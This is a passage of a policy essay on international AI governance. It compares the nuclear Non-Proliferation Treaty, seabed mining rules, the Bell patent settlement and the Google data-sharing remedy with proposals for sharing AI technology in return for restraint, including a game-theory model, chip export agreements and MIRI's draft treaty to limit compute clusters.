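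An AI agreement would be harder to write. In 1946 governments owned the atomic industry, which had few commercial uses, whereas private companies own most of AI and already sell it worldwide. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that more nuclear weapons add little security once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful, so a government would risk more by letting a rival get ahead.

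### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: civil technology in return for restraint

Countries eventually agreed to a less ambitious exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left bombs and dangerous plants under national control. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that nobody moved material from civilian plants into weapons.

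Article IV sets out what they would get in return. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The wording is broad, but it doesn't entitle any country to a specific reactor or quantity of uranium, and suppliers still choose their customers and set their prices.

Suppliers used that freedom after 1974. India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device that year with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became very reluctant to sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, the two ways to make bomb material. Many developing countries consider this a breach of Article IV. The exporters reply that the article covers only peaceful use.

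Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Article IV isn't the only reason the number stayed low, since American security guarantees and the threat of sanctions also deterred countries from building weapons.

Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear help made weapons programmes more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to do so. He argued that a civilian programme attracts scrutiny and gives a country more to lose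 from sanctions.

Proposals for an AI agency modelled on the IAEA rely on this precedent, but civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A supplier can sell a reactor without selling an enrichment plant, whereas a model that helps to design a medicine may also help to design a pathogen. Selling access to a model is closer to selling a reactor than handing over the weights is, because the provider can filter use and cut off access.

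### Deep-sea mining: a duty that companies never had to perform

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, would have made sharing a legal duty for private companies. In the 1970s several groups of Western companies had developed machinery to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Developing countries feared that a few rich countries would take all the nodules. The convention therefore created an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters, and gave it a mining company of its own, the Enterprise.

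The Enterprise would begin with no sites and no technology, so the convention required its competitors to supply both. Anyone who applied for a licence had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would then reserve one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Article 5 of the convention's Annex III dealt with technology, and every mining contract had to include its terms:

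- If the Authority asked, the company had to make the technology it was using available to the Enterprise, including designs, manuals and training, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".
- The Authority could ask only if the Enterprise could not find equally useful technology on the open market.
- If the company used special equipment that belonged to someone else, it needed the owner's written promise to supply the Enterprise too. Without that promise it could not use the equipment.
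- A developing country that wanted to mine a reserved site could benefit from the same duties.
- The duties would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The Enterprise would have had to pay for the technology, so these terms were milder than "compulsory transfer" suggests. But President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign, citing the "mandatory transfer of private technology" among his reasons. He also objected that the United States would have too little say in the Authority's decisions, that amendments could bind it without its approval, and that the rules overall would deter mining. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. The United States had an alternative because a 1980 law let its government license American companies to mine without a treaty.

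By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but most were developing countries that lacked the equipment and money for a mine. Metal prices had fallen, and no company was mining the deep seabed commercially. Governments rewrote the mining rules in an Agreement adopted in July 1994, which states that Article 5 of Annex III "shall not apply". The Enterprise must now look for technology on the open market or in joint ventures. If it can't find any, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate, on commercial terms and with protection for intellectual property.

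Britain, Germany and Japan then joined. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it, so the duty to transfer technology can't have been the only obstacle.

No company ever transferred technology under Article 5, so the case doesn't show whether the duty would have helped the Enterprise or discouraged investment. It shows only that the countries with the technology would not accept the duty, even with payment and a time limit. They did accept the reserved sites, which are still in the rules, probably because giving up half of an unmined area seemed a smaller loss than training a competitor. If so, AI companies might object less to reserving part of each new cluster for other countries than to handing over their algorithms.

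### The Bell patents

The Bell System was the American telephone monopoly, owned by AT&T. It ran most of the country's telephone lines, made its own equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and did research at Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of the system, because Bell's telephone companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, leaving other manufacturers with almost no customers.

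The two sides settled in January 1956. Bell kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents free of charge to American companies, except a few large firms that already had exchange agreements with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. Bell also had to limit its business to telecommunications and government work.

The settlement covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer studied its effects in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). They measured later innovation by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. If citations to Bell's patents rose faster than citations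 to the comparison patents after 1956, the likely cause was the settlement and not a general boom in electronics.

Citations did rise faster. A 2017 version of the study puts the increase at 17% over the first five years, mostly from young and small companies. All of the increase came from outside telecommunications, and the economists found no effect among makers of telephone equipment. These companies could now use Bell's inventions without paying, but Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric.

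Evidence from after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984 supports this explanation. *The Breakup of the Bell System and Its Impact on US Innovation*, by Watzinger and Schnitzer, found that American telecommunications patenting rose by 19% after the breakup, driven by companies with no connection to Bell. Free patents had not helped the equipment makers while Bell controlled the customers, but innovation increased after it lost that control.

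Patent citations miss inventions that companies keep secret. The ban on Bell entering other industries may also explain part of the increase there, since small electronics companies no longer had to fear Bell as a competitor. Still, the Bell case is the best evidence available on what compelled sharing of knowledge does, and it raises the question of what else a recipient would need.

Compute is usually the obstacle for a would-be frontier AI developer. A country that received the best algorithms but had only a few thousand chips would be in much the same position as the equipment makers of 1956. Its hospitals, software companies and universities could be more like the small electronics firms, because adapting an existing model takes far less compute than training one. Sharing weights or algorithms could therefore spread the use of AI widely while leaving the frontier to the same few developers.

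### Google's search data

The most important current case also started with a monopoly. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its position in online search by paying phone makers, browser companies and mobile networks to make it the exclusive default. The contracts covered about half of all American searches. They also denied rivals the data that search engines learn from, such as which results people click.

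In *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), the judge ordered Google to share some of that data. By the time he considered remedies, chatbots had become the most promising challengers to Google, and he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into their market. OpenAI and similar companies can therefore apply for the data, as can rival search engines.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) describes two forms of sharing ordered by the court. Google must provide data from its index of web pages and records of how users interact with results, including how long they hover over a link. It must also supply finished search results and text advertisements under five-year licences, so that a new competitor can offer a good service while it builds its own. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results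 for no more than 40% of its queries. The judgment runs for six years, and a committee of technical experts helps supervise it.

Mehta set out the detailed conditions that December, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). A company must show every year that it meets data security standards, poses no risk to American national security and has a real plan to compete with Google. It may not sell the data or pass it on without permission. It may use the data to improve its own products, but it can't train language models on the finished results that Google supplies. Google proposed the annual check. The government had preferred to investigate only when it suspected a problem, but Mehta replied that by then the harm might already have happened.

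These conditions are more practical than anything in the seabed rules, and someone drafting a duty to share AI models could borrow most of them. But they depend on a court that can punish a company for breaking its licence, and no court has that power over a foreign government.

Google may also still hold the equivalent of Bell's captive customers. Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, through which Americans make about 20% of their searches. He also let it keep paying to be the default search engine, as long as the deals are not exclusive and last no more than a year. He reasoned that banning the payments could badly hurt the browser companies and phone makers that rely on them. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026), who works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in the case, complains that these decisions leave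 Google its most dangerous competitive weapons. If most people never change the default, better data will help Google's rivals less than it should.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned or, failing that, wants AI companies denied access to the data. The government wants the payments to Apple and others stopped, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In May 2026 Mehta turned down Google's request to suspend the sharing during the appeal, though Google can ask again. He called the request premature because the sharing was still months away, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reported.

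The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides have asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. More than two years after Google lost the case, there are still no results to show whether the shared data helps anyone.

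### Would compelled sharing discourage investment?

A company has less reason to pay for inventions it expects to share with competitors. The competitors may also do less work of their own if they can wait for someone else's. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks DC Circuit to Reject Decree That Exceeds the Equitable Bounds* (2026) makes a similar argument against the Google order, warning that forced sharing could weaken competition and encourage rivals to sue for a share of a successful company's assets. Google also says that AI companies have done extremely well without needing to "free-ride", according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026).

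Mehta took the second worry seriously when he set the price of finished results. The government wanted Google to supply them at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more. He refused because such a low price would discourage other companies from entering the business. Google must instead offer terms no worse than those its other customers get.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that access to data can encourage a competitor to build more of its own technology. In testimony quoted by the US Department of Justice, Nick Turley, the head of product for ChatGPT, said finished results would help immediately, while the underlying data would let OpenAI build its own index and depend less on partners. The distinction is sensible, although OpenAI would benefit from the order and so had good reason to draw it. A company that pays for finished results stays dependent on its supplier, much like a country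 that pays for access to a model.

The Bell case gives some reassurance that a company forced to share its technology will keep inventing. Watzinger and colleagues found no large fall in Bell's own patenting after 1956, although Bell moved its research closer to telecommunications. In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied German chemical patents that the United States seized during the First World War and licensed to American companies. They found that American invention in the affected fields rose by about 20%.

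But both were one-time measures that applied to inventions already made. Bell could charge for its later patents, and it was a regulated monopoly that could recover research costs from telephone customers. A standing duty to share every new frontier model would reduce the expected return on future models, and no AI developer has Bell's guaranteed income. The effect would probably depend on how soon developers had to share their models and at what price. A developer that had to license a model at a fair price two years after release would lose much less than one that had to give it away on the first day. People who think frontier AI is advancing too fast would see some loss of investment as an advantage.

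### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's confidential test data was property protected by this clause. The government might owe compensation for data the company submitted while the law promised to keep it secret. It owed nothing for data submitted after the law changed, because the company then knew the terms and chose to accept them in return for permission to sell its product.

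Similar reasoning would probably apply to model weights and training methods, which are valuable partly because they are secret. A law that seized the weights of existing models would be the most likely to require payment. Congress would face less legal risk if it announced the duty to share in advance and made it a condition of a licence to train or sell future models.

Even that might not be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court rejected the claim that farmers had agreed to surrender part of their raisin crop by choosing to sell raisins, because permission to sell an ordinary product is not a special favour from the government. The Court distinguished the Monsanto case by noting that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A government defending an AI law would presumably argue that frontier models are more like dangerous pesticides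 than raisins.

Google's position is weaker because a court found that it had broken the law. Mehta wrote that the income Google expected from search came partly from illegal conduct, so it was acceptable for the remedy to reduce it. That argument would not apply to AI companies that have broken no law. Even companies that have broken the law may not have to share their technology for free. In *Hartford-Empire v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court refused to make a glass machinery company license its patents for free, although it had violated antitrust law, and allowed reasonable royalties instead. No court had to decide whether Bell could be forced to grant free licences, because Bell agreed to them in order to keep Western Electric.

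A treaty would not remove the problem, because American courts don't let treaties override constitutional rights. The United States could still promise other countries access to its companies' models, but it might have to buy that access first. Payment would also address part of the worry about investment, though taxpayers or the receiving countries would have to fund it. Payment would not restore the secrecy of what a company had shared. According to Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026), Google told Mehta that if it shared its data and then won on appeal, it could not recover what it had exposed. A developer would be in the same position if it handed over its weights under a law that the courts later struck down.

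## Sharing in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they promised not to build bombs. Several researchers have proposed a similar exchange for AI. The leading country would share some of its technology, or some of the money and services that come from it, and in return the countries behind would agree not to race for the most dangerous systems.

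There is no world government to enforce such an agreement, so each side would have to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when that would be true. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the paper.

### A pact between a leader and a laggard

The model has two states researching AI, a leader and a laggard. Most discoveries bring an ordinary benefit. One is "transformative AI", which gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage, but nobody knows how many discoveries away it is. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states, whichever one was responsible.

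In each period, both states decide whether to do research, which costs 1. They then see any discoveries and accidents, and the leading state decides how much knowledge to share. Shared knowledge carries no accident risk because the leader has already tested it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| G | The gap: how many discoveries the leader is ahead | 1, 2 or 3 |
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
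| θ | Chance that the next new discovery is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| α | Benefit per period of an ordinary discovery; a state that alone has it gets all of this, and two states that have it get half each | 0.9 |
| λϕ | Expected accident damage to each state, per period, from one state's research | 0.25 |
| τ | Gain per period from reaching transformative AI first | 1 |
| κ | Loss per period from the other state reaching it first | 4 |
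| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.95 |

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. The leader shares nothing when the discovery is transformative AI. If the leader otherwise fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the pact ends for good and both states do what they would have done without it, which in this example is to race.

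The pact is self-enforcing if both sides expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. The laggard would break it by racing at gap G, and the leader by withholding a new discovery, which would start a race at gap G + 1.

The laggard's side of the pact has a fairly simple formula. Let D = δ/(1 − δ), the value today of receiving 1 in every period from the next one onwards. Here D is 19. The pact is then worth this much to the laggard:

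(νD[(1 − θ)α/2 − θκ] − λϕ) / (1 − δ(1 − νθ))

The top line gives the result for an average period, and the bottom line adds up all the periods until transformative AI arrives. In the example, the laggard's share of future discoveries (0.405 inside the square brackets) is only slightly larger than the risk of losing (0.4), and accidents reduce the total to −2.4. The value of racing has to be calculated separately for each gap because the gap changes during the race.

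| Gap | Laggard keeps the pact | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 23.7 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 26.8 | 26.0 | The pact holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 26.8 | 27.3 | The leader stops sharing |

These totals leave out the income each state already gets from what it knows. Both states prefer the pact only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking and would rather race. At a gap of 3, the leader is safe enough that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

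In the example, the laggard accepts a score of −2.4 under the pact because racing would be worse. It would prefer that neither state do any research, since both would then score zero.

The pact does not delay transformative AI much. Under the pact, the leader's research has a 4% chance of reaching it in each period. In a race, the chance is also 4% while one state is ahead, and 6.4% when they are level. The pact improves safety mainly because only one state, rather than two, can cause accidents. A leader with no competitor might also take more care, though the model does not include this. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a complete ban on some research may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

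### Why the gap must be neither too large nor too small

The narrow range in the example depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. If they are worth little, a distant laggard gives up research even if the leader shares nothing. If they are worth somewhat more, a distant laggard would keep researching, but the leader may still share to avoid the accidents that research would cause.

The middle range appears when discoveries are valuable enough that a state far behind keeps going and a state far ahead no longer wants to stop it. If discoveries are even more valuable, both states race whatever the gap between them. Real AI development is probably in one of these two situations, since companies well behind the frontier still find it worthwhile to build models.

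Surprisingly, higher stakes can make the pact easier to reach. If the loss from coming second, κ, were 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would refuse even at a gap of 1, where withholding is worth 27.9 and sharing 26.8. The leader has less reason to share in return for a rival's restraint if losing to that rival would do little harm.

These results partly support Anthropic's view that China will be most willing to cooperate when it is clearly behind. In the model, the laggard becomes more willing as the gap grows, but the leader becomes less willing to give it anything. The United States can widen the gap by blocking chip sales to China and narrow it by allowing them. A government that pursued the largest possible lead could therefore make its rival ready to accept a deal but lose its own interest in one.

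*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a larger lead makes the leader more willing to accept a moratorium and the laggard less willing. A leader with a large lead would probably win anyway, so it gains little by racing while its rival pauses. Such a leader might do best to offer to share technology as well as pause its own work, to bring the laggard in.

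Sharing may not be necessary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies whose race becomes more dangerous the further the leader gets ahead of safety research. In one pattern it studies, the leader races up to a chosen distance and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader shares nothing, and the follower keeps racing while it is behind.

### Why sharing can work where payment fails

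If the leader paid the laggard to stop research, the agreement could collapse before it began. The gap between them would grow with each discovery the leader made, until the laggard could no longer race effectively and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing before the gap grew that large. The leader would foresee that too and stop paying even earlier.

Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the gap stays the same, so the laggard can always go back to racing from where it started. This gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Sharing has this advantage mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In other cases payment also works, and Stafford and Trager found some in which only payment works.

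Access to a finished model is closer to compensation than to sharing in this sense. The recipient can use the model but doesn't learn how to build one, so it falls further behind as the leader advances. Most governments and companies would find access easiest to offer, but it would do little to preserve the recipient's threat to race.

The model also makes the threat stronger than it would be in practice. A laggard that has done no research for years can start again at once, with the same chance of a discovery as before. A real country would have lost researchers and experience. It would also need chips, which don't appear in the model. If the leader shared algorithms but kept its export controls, the laggard might not have the chips to race.

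Measuring what the leader owes would be difficult too. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects to treating knowledge as a quantity that one side can hand over, because the value of knowledge depends on how the recipient interprets it. Stafford and Trager suggest that an agreement could avoid counting discoveries by requiring the leader to release all its research up to a certain date, or particular results on a schedule.

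### Why the two sides need not see everything

The laggard could cheat by doing research in secret, and the leader by hiding its best results. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, asks in a commentary on the United States and China what would stop either country from sharing an inferior model while keeping a better one secret.

Stafford and Trager tested both kinds of cheating. In the first test, the leader can't see whether the laggard does research. The laggard can't benefit from a secret discovery without revealing it, and an accident would also reveal the research. Cheating is still sometimes worthwhile, and then the leader refuses to share from the start. But if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard does better to save its money and accept what the leader gives it.

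In the second test, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. The leader therefore shares one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This works for some parameter values, but the pact can still fail when the leader makes no discoveries for a long time, because it may have nothing left to share and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

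Each test blinds only one side. The two researchers still expect real agreements to need some way to detect large-scale cheating. A few researchers working in secret may not matter much, but a hidden frontier cluster would.

### What could be shared, and why

The model leaves open what form the sharing would take. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report, divide the possibilities into three:

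- **Resources for building AI.** These include compute, data, training methods and skilled people. Several countries could set up a shared pool of compute, or donors could pay for cloud services. A country that lacks one resource may get little from the others, however.
- **Access to finished systems.** Companies could charge less in poorer countries, governments could subsidise use, or developers could publish weights. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or at least 20% of average income in the poorest countries. About a third of the world's people also lacked reliable internet access.
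- **Money.** Companies could promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, or governments could tax AI companies and spend more on foreign aid. Recipients could use the money for whatever they needed most. The record of foreign aid is not encouraging, since only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's spending target in 2023.

The report also distinguishes three motives for sharing. The first is to spread economic growth and better services to poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate AI according to its own needs. The third is geopolitical, since a leading country may share to win allies, gain markets or persuade others to accept safety rules.

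Sharing in return for restraint belongs mostly to the third motive, and it can conflict with the second. A cheap subscription to an American model might greatly improve a country's schools and hospitals without giving it any more control over AI. Helping the country build its own models would give it more control, but the leading country would then have more reason to worry about what those models could do.

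### Chips as the reward

Two proposals from 2024 would use advanced chips to persuade countries to adopt safety rules. Belfield (2024) proposes pairing a new agency with an export agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which also describes an allied development project.

The International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier AI, check that members followed them, and help countries benefit from the technology. At first, national testing institutes would share their methods, governments would turn the best ones into common standards, and the agency would compare companies' published policies with their practices. Later, inspectors would visit data centres, where they could check randomly chosen chips for tampering without looking at what the chips were computing.

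The Secure Chips Agreement would supply the incentive. Its members would not export large numbers of advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards, though a country could qualify later. Belfield proposes four steps:

1. Each advanced chip gets an identification number, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
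2. The last recorded holder becomes responsible for any chip that goes missing, and inspectors carry out random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. A chip could reveal roughly where it is by how long it takes to answer a signal, or slow down unless it receives regular authorisation.
4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Withholding chips is a suitable way to enforce the agreement because new chips quickly make old ones obsolete, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The main chip supply companies are also concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries' governments would share an interest in preventing a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules.

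Some of the evidence has become less favourable since 2024. Belfield relied on assessments that chip smuggling was relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimates are much higher. He also expected the export controls to continue because both American parties supported them. The controls have continued, but the January 2026 rule on H200 sales doesn't require China to adopt AI safety rules, and the United States can no longer offer the chips sold under it as a reward for doing so.

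*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar exchange with a larger role for sharing. Members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep high-risk systems and the means of building them away from countries outside the agreement. Sharing would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments. Recipients would help design the benefits and could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power for running them, training, and cash.

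An international organisation would write the standards, and each government would put them into its own law. Experts from the organisation and from other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to chips and models. O'Keefe admits that this works best if private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government would find it harder to police its own military project.

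Neither proposal exactly matches the pact in the model, because members could continue frontier research if they followed common safety rules. These plans therefore fit countries that buy chips and have no frontier developer, such as Saudi Arabia, better than they fit China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely at first. He argues that China would still be better off than under a complete ban, because it could qualify for chips by accepting verified safety rules. But China, the rival whose restraint matters most, would start outside the agreement and have no say in those rules.

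### Would sharing make a rival stronger?

In the model, sharing has to add to the laggard's knowledge, because that growing knowledge makes the leader keep its word. The policy proposals start from the opposite concern. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. He wants benefits that help recipients but are of little use to a country that defects, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to design them.

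Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could start a race that would not otherwise have happened. A country far behind may decide that racing is pointless, but may think it has a chance if shared technology brings it closer. The pact in the model avoids this by never letting the gap shrink. A real agreement could hardly be so exact, especially if the recipient was also buying or smuggling chips.

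Sharing money or access to models is less risky than sharing weights or training methods, but a government can spend the money on chips, and a developer with access to a strong model can train its own on the answers. Safety research is perhaps the safest thing to share, because knowing how to test a model or prevent an accident reduces the danger to both countries, though some of the same knowledge also makes models more useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which the follower has to use the leader's safety research.

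Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with AI tools for specific purposes, such as farming or health care. These would help people in poorer countries and pose little danger. But China is unlikely to give up frontier research in return for farming software, and the benefits that might persuade it are the ones the United States would least like to share.

### Can the leader take it back?

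The leader can easily withdraw access to a model, but chips already sold keep working until they wear out or become obsolete, unless they need regular authorisation. The power to withdraw makes sharing safer for the leader and riskier for the recipient.

The risk grows as the recipient comes to depend on what it gets. A country might run its tax office and hospitals on a foreign model and let its own AI industry shrink. Dennis and colleagues point out that sudden withdrawal could then leave it worse off than if it had never taken part. The threat of withdrawal alone could win the leader concessions on trade or foreign policy. Washington's reversals on the H20 chip give buyers good reason to doubt that any terms will last.

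The leader's promises matter most after it has won the race, when they are also weakest. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, describes a scenario in which China promises to let Western countries develop their own systems if it reaches radically transformative AI first. To keep China from breaking that promise afterwards, it argues, both sides would have to build safeguards into the systems beforehand and monitor each other's development to make sure they were there. The same problem applies to an American promise. In Stafford and Trager's model, the game ends once the leader has won, and the leader has no further duty to share.

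### A duty or a tool of foreign policy?

American policy advice often treats access as a tool. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to promote useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries would want less frontier compute of their own. It also called for safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. These aims may be sensible for the United States, and the recipients could still benefit. But this kind of sharing is meant to keep frontier compute concentrated in the United States.

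Dennis and colleagues describe how the leader could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would be giving something up for access it might have had anyway. Even conditions that are really meant for safety, such as monitoring how a country uses shared chips, limit the independence that some governments hope to gain.

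The two chip proposals would make access less arbitrary, because a country would know what it had to do to qualify. Under Belfield's proposal, an international agency would help judge compliance, which is fairer than leaving the decision to the US Commerce Department. His agreement would permit exports to countries that comply, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to sell to them, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't entitle any country to a particular reactor.

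O'Keefe proposes that the countries that gain most from frontier AI should have a duty to contribute to programmes that spread its benefits. He leaves the amount to negotiation. Enforcement would be uneven, because expulsion would be a serious punishment for a country that needs American chips and models but a weak one for the United States.

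## A draft treaty that limits clusters without sharing capabilities

In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that would stop frontier AI research everywhere, including in the United States. Stafford and Trager's pact and the two chip agreements would all let it continue somewhere. The treaty would not oblige the leading countries to let others use their models, but developers would have to show an international inspection body the code and data behind medium-sized training runs, and hand over the trained model on request.

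The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. It adds that people who doubt this danger might still support a halt because they fear mass unemployment or misuse of AI.

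As in Stafford and Trager's example, a halt on research would suit the trailing country much better than the leader. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the treaty's drawbacks, and their treaty offers the United States little in return except safety. The United States would therefore sign only if its leaders decided that the race was too dangerous to continue. Scher and colleagues say neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign in mid-2025.

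### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could add other countries later. It would decide by consensus, so either government could block a proposal. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the technical limits. The council would appoint the body's director-general to a four-year term. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

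Other members would have duties but no vote. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council could invite some of them to its debates. An amendment would bind everyone as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to those two governments. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because no agreement can work without both countries and a small council can change the rules quickly.

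The vetoes would also let China and the United States block enforcement against themselves, because both a surprise inspection of a suspected site and a finding that a country has broken the rules need the council's consensus. Each would therefore rely on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other. If one caught the other cheating, it could act without asking the council first.

### What members could train and own

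The draft sorts training by the total compute it uses:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and gives the technical body copies of the model on request |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
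| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The draft would ban training with more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which European law starts to impose special duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that much to train. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025.

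A second set of rules covers the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared building open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move the smaller ones into declared sites and submit a register of every chip in them. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Private owners could keep their data centres, and a company whose chips had to move could use them remotely.

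The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could limit how many the world makes each year. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent, because a country could build up its own chip industry as a member and then leave.

### Countries that stay outside

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the treaty. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the drafters suggest members could stop this too. The main reward for joining would be permission to own chips and run existing models on them. Members of Belfield's chip agreement, by contrast, could also train new frontier models.

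If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the attacker could not use the operation to take territory or change the government. Scher and colleagues think a clear threat would deter violations. Other countries could also use force against a country with no vote on the council, to uphold limits it had no part in setting.

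Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make joining the treaty difficult. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power, under which it accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training hard to break. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format. If a training run uses half of that capacity, sixteen chips deliver:

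16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

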